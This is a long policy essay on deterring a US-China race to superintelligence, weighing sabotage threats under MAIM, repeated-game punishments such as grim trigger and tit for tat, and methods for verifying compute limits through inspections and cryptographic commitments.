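Even a clear red line is useless if rivals cannot see who has crossed it. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the easiest things to watch, such as chips and data centres, are unreliable measures of progress. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, which needed far less computing power than its American counterparts, partly because of better algorithms. Leading AI work is also spread across many companies and sites, and a government can spread false information about its progress.

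The United States might miss a new technique that puts China far ahead, or it might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence.

If secret sprints are rare, most alarms may be false. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance in any year that China is secretly sprinting, and that American intelligence agencies raise the alarm in 80 percent of the years when it is and 10 percent of the years when it is not. In any year, the chance of a correct alarm is then 4 percent (0.05 × 0.8) and the chance of a false one is 9.5 percent (0.95 × 0.1). About 70 percent of alarms would be false, so a government that attacked after every alarm would usually be attacking a rival that was not secretly sprinting.

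Arnold also describes how the fear of error could reinforce itself. A state that thinks its rival is about to attack has a reason to attack first, and the rival knows this. Spying might make matters worse, because the spies who check on a rival's progress can also steal its secrets.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden advances make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They want states to reduce the danger through transparency and verification, including AI-assisted inspections of data centres. MAIM did not create the uncertainty, but a policy of attacking before the rival succeeds makes a mistaken estimate of the rival's progress more dangerous, because the government has less time to discover the mistake.

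### Whether sabotage can stop a project or only delay it

Hendrycks and Khoja consider today's AI projects easy to disrupt. Building a leading model takes hardware worth billions of dollars, housed in data centres so large and hot that a state would struggle to put them underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

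Abecassis thinks sabotage would delay AI development but not halt it. Developers can restore an earlier copy of a damaged model, and their hardware is spread across different sites and operators. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium-enrichment plant, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games that Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both countries down without stopping either.

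Larger attacks also have limits. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, critiqued MAIM in a 2025 paper, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. As Mazarr summarises it, neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that algorithms and chips would keep improving during any delay, until a leading project no longer needed a huge data centre. If cyber defences also improved, missiles might be the only threat left.

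The RAND critique also questions whether even successful sabotage would deter. A state loses its project whether it gives the project up or rivals destroy it, so it may as well try. Gan's example can illustrate how much this matters. A state that complies gets 2.5. If it cheats and its rival stops the project in time to restore mutual restraint, it gets 1.9, because racing lowers its payoff by 0.8, whereas restraint would have lowered it by 0.2. If nobody stops it, it gets 3.2.

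Cheating therefore offers a gain of 0.7, against a loss of 1.3 (3.2 − 1.9) if sabotage succeeds. Sabotage deters cheating only if the overall chance that the rival detects the project, acts and succeeds is at least 0.7 / 1.3, or about 54 percent. If the rival had a 70 percent chance of detecting the project and a 90 percent chance of then acting, its sabotage would have to work about 85 percent of the time. Sabotage takes away the gain from cheating but adds little further punishment, whereas a resumed race would leave the cheater 2.2 worse off and so would need only a 32 percent chance of happening.

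False alarms raise the requirement. Let f be the chance that a complying state suffers sabotage anyway, and assume that the damage is the same as for a cheater. Complying then brings R − f × L, and the enforcement condition becomes

(q − f) × L ≥ T − R.

If the loss L is 1.3, a 10 percent chance of sabotage by mistake raises the required chance of successful sabotage, q, from 54 to 64 percent.

If sabotage only delays a project, the attacker also has to repeat it. Suppose each successful attack delays the project by six months. Holding it back for five years would take ten successes in a row. Even if each attack had a 94 percent chance of success, the chance of all ten succeeding would be only 54 percent, and the target would be learning to defend itself.

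Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM can be useful even against a rival determined to race. The rival would have to divert money from research to protection. A threat aimed at the riskiest methods, such as an intelligence recursion, might push it towards safer ones. A state that ignored repeated warnings would also reveal its intentions. Delaney adds that a state that suspected tampering might not trust its own AI with military tasks. These benefits are real, but most come from slowing a rival or learning about it, and they do not show that the threat would stop it from racing.

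The defender who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's article also counts stealing a rival's model as sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two states. Theft may preserve the balance of power, but it leaves two states with a dangerous system instead of one and doesn't prevent either from losing control of it.

### Whether the saboteur would accept the risk

The target of sabotage can threaten to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might accept the risk of American dominance rather than risk nuclear war. An American government that wanted to race could commit to massive retaliation, strengthen its data centres and hide its progress. It might also disbelieve Chinese threats, because Delaney observes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to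 little.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as governments understand what superintelligence could do. After all, mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They think a bid for total dominance could count as an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence. But the target would decide how to respond, and it might see its project as ordinary research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that MAIM works only if the main governments already believe in it. A government that does not may race ahead without expecting an attack, then treat the attack as unprovoked.

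Covert interference is much less likely than a missile strike to start a nuclear war, so the risk might well fall below the 1.5 percent limit calculated in the previous section. A threat of covert interference is therefore more believable. But the mildest forms of sabotage are the easiest to recover from. If a state had to destroy data centres to stop a project, it would face the same objections that apply to bombing a nuclear power.

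### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

Nuclear retaliation answers an attack that has already happened. The victim can usually tell that the attack has taken place and who launched it, and its surviving weapons allow it to respond. It can therefore afford to wait. In Tan's model of a nuclear standoff, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds

(1 − π) × D / π,

where π is the chance of destroying all of the enemy's weapons and D is the damage from retaliation. (This leaves out the cost of launching the strike.) If the damage is 100 and the chance of complete success is 10 percent, the prize has to be worth more than 900. Each side can be fairly confident that the other will not attack.

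A state that waited for its rival to complete a superintelligence might be unable to respond effectively. MAIM therefore requires states to act earlier, based on a forecast of what the rival's project will become. Mazarr argues that this reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first. He and his colleagues warned that MAIM could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

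Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM relies on pre-emption, and they compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran, unlike the United States or China, could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja consider it unfair to judge MAIM by the assumptions behind MAD, which has prevented nuclear war even when those assumptions were strained. They also have the more modest goal of delaying superintelligence for some years while states build a more stable system.

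### Whether a deniable attack can carry a clear threat

Secrecy makes sabotage safer for the attacker but makes the attacker's warning harder to understand. Wildeford and Delaney count being able to identify an attacker among the conditions that make nuclear deterrence work. Advanced AI could help a state imitate another country's methods, so the victim of a cyberattack might not know whom to blame.

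Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM does not depend on attribution. A government that expects its project to be sabotaged has less reason to start it, whoever the saboteur is. This is true when the aim is to make projects fail. Enforcing an agreement is harder because sabotage, like sanctions, has to stop if the target complies, and the target has to believe that the sabotage will stop.

An unexplained failure might be an accident, a crime or the work of a third country. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it has little hope of competing. If Russia attacked an American project while a US-China agreement was in force, Washington might conclude that China had broken the agreement. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes a crisis exercise about a cyberattack that might have come from a rogue AI. Participants stressed the need to identify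 the attacker quickly to choose the right response.

A saboteur could deny an attack in public but privately admit it to the target's leaders and state its conditions for stopping. The leaders might give way more easily if their public did not know a rival had forced them to. But the saboteur would have to prove its role, because the leaders might otherwise suspect a bluff. The proof might help the target repair the weakness that the attack exploited, and the target could also publish the proof to justify retaliation.

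### Enforcing an agreement or replacing one

Hendrycks and Khoja say that the most basic form of MAIM needs no treaty, because each state can rely on its own spies and saboteurs. But they expect it to lead to agreements. Suspicious rivals would not accept a halt in development without some way to detect and stop violations, and the threat of sabotage could persuade reluctant states to accept inspections.

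Abecassis finds this circular. A state cannot credibly threaten to attack a project for crossing a line it cannot monitor, and it needs inspections to monitor the line. To get those inspections, it might have to threaten AI projects that are not dangerous, or targets unrelated to AI. Other states would have good reason to resist such blackmail, and inspections obtained this way would be hard to trust.

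An agreement reached by other means would avoid this difficulty. The two sides would have set the limits together, and inspections would provide evidence of a violation. Limited sabotage would then have a clearer meaning and give the injured side an option between a diplomatic protest and a missile strike. The saboteur would have to keep to the limits itself. Delaney expects that China would provoke American escalation if it sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own.

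Sabotage would also remain possible only if both sides left their AI projects vulnerable. Delaney lists measures that a supporter of MAIM might favour, such as building data centres in remote places and not aiming for the highest level of cybersecurity. The same weaknesses would help criminals and third countries steal the most dangerous models. Each government would have to trust that its rival was leaving itself equally exposed.

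Some work from 2026 instead proposes making AI projects harder to sabotage. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States disperse and protect its own so that no attack could succeed. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want a more resilient AI industry, without limits on the pace of progress. Better protection would make a surprise attack less tempting and a false alarm less dangerous. But it would also protect a state that was breaking an agreement, and hidden or dispersed projects would be harder to inspect. The other side would need a punishment that did not depend on reaching the cheater's data centres, such as resuming the race itself.

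## Resuming the race as the punishment

A state that catches its rival breaking an AI agreement can start racing again without needing allies or attacking anything. In Gan's example, it also ends up better off than if it kept holding back alone, and the cheater loses more than it would from sabotage. But both states are then back in the dangerous race they had agreed to avoid.

### How the threat works when the game repeats

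Suppose the two states play repeated rounds, and in each round each state gets one of Gan's four payoffs. A round lasts about as long as a state needs to notice what its rival did and respond. Let w be the weight a state gives to the next round compared with the current one. This weight is close to 1 if a government is patient and expects the game to continue, and lower if it is impatient or thinks the game may soon end.

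The simplest way to use the threat is a strategy called grim trigger. A state limits its AI as long as both states have always done so, and races forever after any defection. If both follow this strategy, each gets R in every round, for a total of R / (1 − w). A state that defects gets T once and P in every later round. Defecting does not pay as long as

R / (1 − w) ≥ T + w × P / (1 − w),

which rearranges to

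w ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

*Playing Against the Machine* (2026), a study of people playing the repeated dilemma with AI systems, uses the same condition. With Gan's payoffs, the weight w must be at least 0.7 / 2.2, or about 0.32. Deterrence in the one-round example required the same chance of detection, because in both cases the cheater risks falling from T to P. If w is 0.9, cooperating forever is worth 2.5 / 0.1 = 25 and defecting is worth 3.2 + 9 = 12.2, so the threat of resuming the race is enough to deter defection without a court or world government.

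Even a slow response can deter cheating. If the rival resumes racing only after k rounds of cheating, the condition becomes w^k ≥ 0.32, which a weight of 0.9 satisfies for up to ten rounds.

The threat of a permanent race is believable only if P exceeds S. In Gan's example, P drops below S once the chance of catastrophe in a two-state race passes the 53 percent calculated earlier. T and R do not change, so each state is still tempted to cheat, but neither would want to answer cheating by racing. Game theorists call this game Chicken. A race that both governments consider close to suicidal is therefore a poor punishment, unless it is also dangerous enough with one racer to remove the temptation to cheat. (Gan's own test of whether restarting is credible comes up in the next section.)

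A short race can be a believable threat even if P is slightly below S, because a state may accept a loss now to restore the agreement. Suppose P is 0.5 and S is 0.6. A state that tolerates cheating forever gets 0.6 a round, worth 6 in total at a weight of 0.9. If one round of racing brings the cheater back to the agreement, the state gets 0.5 + 0.9 × 25 = 23, so a reputation for following through can be worth the short-term loss.

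Short punishments also avoid a weakness of grim trigger. After a breach, both states would be better off forgiving it than racing forever (25 instead of 10), so a cheater may count on being forgiven. On Gan's original numbers, states can forgive a breach after a single round of mutual racing and still deter cheating, because the cheater loses 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 from that round, more than the 0.7 it gained.

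### Many possible outcomes and a last round

Grim trigger is one application of the folk theorem, which Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved in a general form in 1986. If the players are patient enough, almost any outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself can be an equilibrium. In Gan's example, a state can guarantee itself 1.0 a round by always racing, so mutual restraint, which gives each state 2.5, qualifies.

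Many less equal arrangements are also equilibria. The United States could race in every fourth round while China always held back. The United States would then average about 2.7 and China about 2.0, which is still twice what China would get from a permanent race. Racing in every round also remains an equilibrium. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the large number of equilibria to memory, because the set grows enormously once players can respond to what happened earlier. The theorem therefore shows that two states can cooperate without an enforcer, but it does not show that they will or on what terms.

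The threat of resuming the race cannot sustain restraint if both sides know in advance which round is the last. Neither has future cooperation to protect in that round, so both race. Because both expect this, restraint in the round before earns no reward, and they race then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. However, *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) cites experiments in which people who knew the length of the game often cooperated at first and stopped near the end.

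*New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) offers one explanation for early cooperation. It assumes that a player chooses a single probability of keeping to grim trigger and applies it in every round, so the player cannot plan to cheat only in the last round. Under this assumption, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperation holds in any game of three or more rounds. But the assumption fits states badly, because a government can plan to cooperate until the last round and then cheat.

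The political scientist James Fearon offers a better reply in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998). He argues that the last-round problem has little practical importance because it can disappear if the players are unsure when the game will end. Nobody knows when a state might build superintelligence, and this uncertainty makes cooperation easier. The problem would return if both governments could see that a project was about to succeed.

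### Tit for tat and false alarms

Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two tournaments to find strategies that do well in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Evolutionary games on graphs* recounts that he invited game theorists to submit computer programs to play against each other. The winner was tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. Axelrod published the results and invited new entries, and tit for tat won again. On Gan's numbers, tit for tat deters cheating if w is at least 0.37, slightly more than grim trigger requires.

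Tit for tat does badly when players make mistakes. If the United States wrongly concludes that China raced, it races in the next round. China then copies that move, and the two take turns punishing each other. Each averages 1.9 a round instead of 2.5 until another mistake breaks the pattern. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) reran the contest and confirmed that tit for tat was a leading strategy. But when the researchers added random errors, some entries that had originally done only moderately well moved to the top.

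Grim trigger is even more vulnerable to false alarms, since a single one ends the agreement for good. With a 5 percent chance of a false alarm in each round, the agreement has only a 60 percent chance of surviving ten rounds. Governments could reduce the danger by waiting for a second round of evidence before responding. In Gan's example, a response can come up to ten rounds late and still deter defection.

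The outcome also depends on who knows about the mistake. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2025), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, distinguish public misperceptions, which lead to eventual cooperation, from private ones, which lead to conflict. If both governments know about an alarm, the accused state can at least understand why its rival has started racing, but if only one knows, its response looks to the other like unprovoked cheating.

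People seem to respond to a rival's racing by racing themselves. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 participants played a simulated race in pairs. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps but added to their risk of a setback if they won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round.

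Players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Falling behind also made them more likely to choose it, and those who started with an unsafe choice tended to make more of them later. Raising the maximum risk of a setback from 60 to 90 percent made no significant difference. These results give some support to the threat of a resumed race, because they suggest that players respond to an opponent's unsafe choice even when racing is risky for them. They also suggest that a mistaken accusation could be hard to undo. But the risk in the experiment fell only on the player who took it, unlike the risk of an AI catastrophe. The researchers also had not planned these analyses in advance.

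### When cheating could win the race outright

The repeated game assumes that the injured state can still punish in the next round. A state that secretly develops a decisive AI system may end the game before its rival can respond. Fearon notes a similar difficulty in civil wars, where a faction that breaks a power-sharing deal and seizes the state may be able to eliminate or permanently weaken its opponents, so tit for tat cannot protect them.

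Let b be the chance that a cheater wins outright before its rival responds. Winning is worth 40 from the next round on, the equivalent of 4.0 a round at a weight of 0.9. If the cheater does not win, a permanent race follows, worth 10. Defecting is then worth

3.2 + 0.9 × [40 × b + 10 × (1 − b)] = 12.2 + 27 × b.

Cooperating is worth 25, so defecting pays once b is above about 0.47. (If the winner received the 40 immediately, the threshold would be 0.46.) The value of 40 is illustrative, and the result depends heavily on it:

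| Value of winning outright | Chance of winning above which cheating pays |
|---|---|
| 24 | Cheating never pays |
| 30 | 71% |
| 40 | 47% |
| 100 | 16% |

More patience does not solve the problem. A government that cares more about the future is easier to deter in the ordinary repeated game, but here it also cares more about the lasting benefits of victory. If winning brings 4.0 in every later round, the threshold rises from 27 percent at a weight of 0.5 on the future to 47 percent at 0.9, but it never exceeds 50 percent. Beyond that point, the threat of a resumed race cannot deter a government, however patient it is.

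Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000) argue in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* that two states that understand each other perfectly may still fight because the winner gains a permanent advantage, and that war becomes more likely as the future matters more to them. Their argument applies to an AI race to the extent that an early lead is permanent.

### RAND's repeated race

In the repeated version of the RAND model, the game ends when one country develops AGI. Abraham and colleagues let the two countries choose in each round between the baseline pace and the faster one. AGI arrives in that round with probability 1 − p, and the countries then get the payoffs from the one-round model. Otherwise, both receive interim returns, which are their earnings from incremental progress, and play again. Here, T′, R′, P′ and S′ are the interim returns in the same four situations as T,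 R, P and S.

In the simplest version, each country picks one pace and keeps it until AGI arrives. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium if

(1 − p) × (T − R) < p × (R′ − T′).

In a prisoner's dilemma, the temptation payoff (T) is larger than the reward for mutual cooperation (R), so restraint survives only if mutual restraint brings higher interim returns than racing alone.

Countries that can respond to each other do not need this. Under grim trigger, a country compares restraint until AGI arrives with one round of cheating followed by mutual acceleration. Restraint is better if

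R + [p / (1 − p)] × R′ > (1 − p) × T + p × (T′ + P + [p / (1 − p)] × P′).

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the expected number of rounds of interim returns before AGI arrives. If there are no interim returns, the condition simplifies to the earlier one, p > (T − R) / (T − P), with p, the chance of another round, replacing the weight w. In the first RAND example, where T is 6.6, R is 6.0 and P is 5.0, restraint then holds if p is above 0.6 / 1.6 = 0.375. At that value, AGI arrives after 1.6 rounds on average, so the threat of a resumed race can work even when AGI seems close.

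Interim returns can change this result completely. The values below are again illustrative:

| Interim returns | R′ | T′ | P′ | Restraint holds if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | p is above 0.375 |
| Mutual restraint pays more than mutual racing | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | p is above about 0.39 |
| Mutual racing pays more than mutual restraint | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 | Never |

Abraham and colleagues conclude that if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, long-term cooperation is possible as long as R′ exceeds P′. That condition may not hold, because two countries that both race could get better products and faster growth for years before AGI arrives. The longer they expected to wait, the more these gains would count against restraint. Mutual restraint would be better for both countries in the meantime if racing mostly made them spend more to stay level.

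Two of the model's assumptions favour cooperation. First, the chance of reaching AGI is the same in every round, though Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that it may rise as knowledge accumulates. If it does, restraint that holds while AGI is distant could fail as it gets closer. Second, racing changes which country is likely to reach AGI first but not how soon AGI arrives. If cheating made AGI arrive sooner, the cheater would have a better chance of reaching it before any punishment began.

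### A long future makes terms harder to settle

Two states have to choose an agreement before they can enforce it, and the American lead makes that choice difficult. Equal limits on computing power would eliminate the United States' advantage, while a freeze at current levels would preserve it. Both states might prefer either deal to a race and still disagree about which to sign.

Fearon models reaching and enforcing an agreement as two phases. In the first, each state holds out for the deal it prefers until one of them gives way, and both are worse off without an agreement while they wait. In the second, they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under grim trigger. If they care a lot about the future, cooperation in the second phase is easier to sustain because the threat of punishment matters more to them. But a deal is harder to reach in the first phase, because a better deal is worth more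 if it will last for decades, and a state that cares about the future almost as much as the present loses little by waiting another year.

In one of Fearon's examples, the better deal is worth 20 percent more than the worse one and both governments discount the future by 10 percent a year. Even in the least efficient equilibrium, they have a 63 percent chance of agreeing within a year. The same formula gives 39 percent at a discount rate of 5 percent and about 10 percent at a rate of 1 percent.

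The early Cold War fits this pattern. In June 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. Fearon sees this as holding out for better terms, but the political scientist Matthew Evangelista thinks that most American officials preferred an unlimited arms race to any agreement they could imagine reaching. On AI, Washington might hold out because it expects export controls to widen its lead, and Beijing because it expects Chinese chips to close the gap.

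Fearon's model allows only two deals, and the result is weaker if states can choose a compromise between them. In models where states know each other's priorities and can propose any compromise, they typically agree at once. Long delays can return when they are unsure of each other's priorities. Talks would also go faster if both governments thought they had only a few years to prevent a dangerous race, because neither would gain much by spending those years holding out for better terms. But each would also have less to lose from punishment.

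Fearon's argument also implies that states have no reason to bargain seriously over a deal they expect to be unable to enforce, though they may sign something vague for political purposes. When talks become serious, the governments have probably already decided that enforcement is possible. So the scarcity of arguments about cheating in successful negotiations is only weak evidence that cheating is easy to prevent. The "joint guardrails" Trump announced in November 2026 could be a first step towards firmer limits or a vague agreement of the kind Fearon describes.

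### Promises that a change in power would break

A state may also resume the race when nobody has cheated, because it fears what its rival will do later. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) considers two states that share a stream of benefits. Each can fight to secure its expected share, but fighting destroys part of the total.

Suppose two states are dividing benefits worth 100. If they fight today, each expects to get 40 and the war destroys 20. One of them is growing stronger, and by next year it will be able to secure 70 by fighting. It cannot credibly promise its rival more than 30 in return for peace, because once it is stronger it could do better by breaking the promise. The rival can get 40 by fighting now, so it fights. Powell's general condition is that bargaining fails when the shift in power is larger than what the two sides save by not fighting. Here the shift is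 30, from 40 to 70, and the saving is 20.

Advanced AI could greatly shift bargaining strength between states, so a promise to share its benefits would be hard to believe. A rival that doubted the promise would have reason to race while it still could, or in the worst case to attack. Tingley finds that when bargaining strength is about to shift, a higher chance of continued interaction makes war more likely, because the state that expects to lose strength has more future losses to avoid. Mutual restraint can prevent such a shift, but only while both states trust that the restraint will last.

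Small shifts in military power are less dangerous than large ones. Powell examines a model by Fearon in which two states bargain over territory that affects their military strength. If each piece of land changes the balance only slightly, the weaker state gives up territory step by step and never prefers to fight. If one piece would suddenly shift the balance, as a mountain pass might, patient states can go to war over it.

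### If no single advance is decisive

These arguments against the repeated game are strongest when one secret advance can settle the contest, but a lead in AI may not be that decisive. The nuclear powers could probably still retaliate against a rival with superior AI, as Fearon argues. Abraham and colleagues also consider it plausible that a country that comes second in the race would gain from the first one's work.

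A temporary lead may not mean finishing first. In one of Gan's simulations, the leader pauses for 36 months while the follower secretly keeps advancing. The follower overtakes the leader during the pause, but the leader still reaches the most advanced level of AI first, in month 39.6, soon after it restarts. The follower had relied heavily on ideas that spread from the leader. Once it is ahead, it has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's pace. Gan still treats being overtaken as a serious loss, because a state might be able to use even a temporary lead.

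Rivals also cooperate on many issues besides AI, and a cheater can lose all of that cooperation. If this wider cooperation is worth 0.5 a round to each state and ends for good after a breach, the chance of winning needed to make cheating worthwhile rises from 47 to 64 percent in the example where winning is worth 40. But the injured state would also lose 0.5 a round, so it may hesitate to carry out the threat. A false alarm about cheating on AI could also destroy useful agreements on trade or nuclear weapons.

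Gradual AI progress may help more. *Evolutionary games on graphs* recommends dividing one large prisoner's dilemma into many small ones with an uncertain end, so that strategies such as tit for tat can work. If AI advances in small steps, the race already has this structure, and a state whose rival defects has several chances to respond before it loses.

The threat to resume the race deters cheating better when the injured state responds quickly. If a secret project has a 10 percent chance of winning outright in each round and winning is worth 40, a cheater that faces a response after one round can expect 14.9, compared with 25 from keeping the agreement. If the response comes after four rounds, the cheater can expect 24.7, still slightly less than it would get from keeping the agreement. If it comes after five, the figure rises to 26.8, and the threat no longer deters cheating.

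## Detecting a secret advance in time

The threat to resume the race deters cheating only if the other state can still catch up once it finds out. A breakout is a secret advance that gives the cheater a decisive lead before the other state responds. The response window is the time between the start of a breakout and the point when a response would be too late. An agreement therefore needs a way to detect cheating within this window, by means both states will accept.

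### What an outsider can see

Advanced AI requires computing power, data and algorithms. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, consider computing power the easiest of these to control because it is physical. Training a leading model takes many specialised chips, which need buildings, electricity and cooling. Data and algorithms are files that people can copy, and a state can hardly prove that no other copy exists. A small experiment may leave no visible trace outside the building.

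Public records already reveal some of the largest sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that Epoch AI has identified facilities holding 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, using sources such as permits, company documents and satellite images. Epoch also traced 15.7 million of the chips, or 78 percent, to the companies that own them. Intelligence agencies can probably do better, but a chip's owner is much easier to identify than its location.

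Cooling equipment is the main feature that distinguishes a data centre from other buildings. Small data centres look more like ordinary buildings, and there are more candidates to check, so finding hidden sites becomes intractable as an agreement's size threshold falls. Pilz and Heim estimate that there are between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, counting only those that somebody has labelled as data centres. Controlling the chip supply would make the search much easier, because if no new chips could reach hidden sites, inspectors would have to find hidden capacity only once, when the agreement began.

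A state might also put data centres in unusual places. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers whether heat, sound or visual surveillance would reveal chips under the sea. It notes that earlier work had not seriously investigated this or established whether anyone could build an underwater site large enough to train a frontier model.

Satellite images can show roughly how large a data centre is, but not whether its chips are serving customers, running safety research or training a forbidden model. Spies might find out, but Harack and colleagues doubt that they could do so reliably, because security practices change. A government that discovers a violation may also keep quiet, because publishing the evidence could expose its source. Satellites and spies can help uncover undeclared sites, but showing that declared sites follow the rules requires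 the cooperation of the state under inspection.

### Checking a computation without reading it

Harack and colleagues compare what states could verify in 2025 with what they could verify after five years of serious effort:

| Type of agreement | In 2025 | After five years of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Sharing AI chips or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same condition |
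| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Rules for computations in data centres | No | Yes |
| Rules for AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

A pause in frontier development belongs in the fourth row. The forecast for that row is hopeful even though its technical assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. One assumption is that developers can split training among many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. Another is that better algorithms may quickly reduce the computing power that a dangerous model needs.

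The main proposal relies on cryptographic commitments. While a data centre runs a computation, trusted hardware produces a short code that commits the owner to a particular program and set of data without revealing either. The owner later sends the program and data to a neutral data centre that both countries built and guard together. Computers there confirm that they match the commitment, test whether the computation followed the rules, and release only the result. Inspectors also have to examine the hardware at every relevant site and keep monitoring it so that nobody can tamper with it.

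Some leading AI chips already have "confidential computing" features that could produce the commitments. New devices in a data centre's network could also produce them, and these could be simple enough for both countries to check. Harack and colleagues think the devices might take as little as several months to design, build and install. Adding new features to the AI chips themselves would take years, and inspectors cannot check the entire structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it. The cost and difficulty of installing the network devices on a large scale remain uncertain, and the neutral data centre is still a proposal.

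A cheater might divide a forbidden training run into a thousand small jobs that each look harmless. Inspectors could detect the project without checking every job. If they tested a random 1 percent of jobs and always recognised a forbidden one, the chance of missing the whole project would be 0.99^1000, or less than one in 20,000. If they recognised a forbidden job only one time in ten, they would still have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one.

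These tests are useless at a site that inspectors do not know about. A state can show them a data centre, but it has no comparable way to prove that it has no others. Counting chips helps, because the more of the world's chips inspectors can account for, the fewer remain for a secret project. A state might make chips in secret, but that would take money and engineers away from its known factories.

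People may also reveal a hidden project. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that a data centre involves researchers, operators, cooling technicians and equipment suppliers. It recommends interviews and whistleblower programmes, and suggests updating chips' built-in software so that the chips report their location, though only as a supplementary check. Harack and colleagues consider checks that depend on people to be quick to set up but too unreliable to support an agreement alone.

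Limits on research would be harder to verify than limits on large training runs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible mechanisms, some for finding covert projects and others for monitoring declared organisations and chips. It ranks them by an informal judgement of their costs and benefits, so the list suggests what governments could try but doesn't prove that any of it would work.

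### When an inspection reveals too much

An inspection that proves compliance can also expose secrets. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is the main obstacle to limiting arms. The inspecting state has to see enough to detect cheating, but if it sees too much, it may prefer to exploit what it has learned rather than keep the agreement. For example, inspectors who visit a military base to look for banned weapons may also learn how best to attack it.

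In Gan's example, inspections deter cheating if they have at least a 32 percent chance of detecting it. If a state could safely accept inspections with up to a 50 percent chance of detection, an agreement would be possible. But if inspections revealed too much once that chance reached 20 percent, no level of inspection would satisfy both states.

In Coe and Vaynman's formal model, a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat, if inspections reveal whether a state is arming and nothing else. Perfect inspections would reveal cheating at once, so the other state could respond just as it would have without a deal. The deal would leave that state no weaker, and both states would save the cost of an arms race for as long as the deal lasted.

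Iraq shows how damaging the trade-off can be. It had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. As a result, the inspections never reassured the outside world, which contributed to the war of 2003. Between the world wars, Britain opposed broad inspections for fear of revealing its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared German rearmament. The great powers did limit the construction of large warships, which spies could track without inspections.

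Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worse when a capability resembles civilian technology, when it is close to other secrets, and when states can produce it quickly and at many sites. They also expect it to be worse for governments that control the press and conceal more of their affairs. On this reasoning, China would find inspections harder to accept than the United States would, although American companies would have many trade secrets to protect.

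In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examine how technology with both civilian and military uses affects cooperation between states. In a later chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, they apply the argument to AI, which they place in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military AI look alike, and both sectors use AI so widely that inspections could expose almost anything. Inspectors can check a nuclear power plant without learning much about a country's conventional forces, but to inspect an AI model they might need its algorithms, its training data and the plans for using it. Vaynman and Volpe therefore think that an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency would fail.

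Part of this argument does not apply to a pause. If an agreement forbids all training runs above a certain size, inspectors do not need to know whether a model is civilian or military. They would still need access to data centres full of secrets, a problem that commitments and a neutral data centre could solve. Harack and colleagues reply that some earlier work, including *Dual Use Deception*, judged AI verification politically infeasible without examining methods that protect privacy. The reply is convincing only if those methods can withstand attacks by the best state hackers, which Harack and colleagues list as a question for further research.

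The two groups agree more closely about AI-enabled weapons, which both consider very difficult to inspect. Vaynman and Volpe suggest making military AI easier to recognise, for instance by running it on separate networks with distinctive hardware. They add that this arrangement is possible only if cheating brings a small and short-lived advantage, and if the first state to develop artificial general intelligence cannot use it to eliminate its rivals. A state that expected a breakout to be decisive would believe that neither condition holds.

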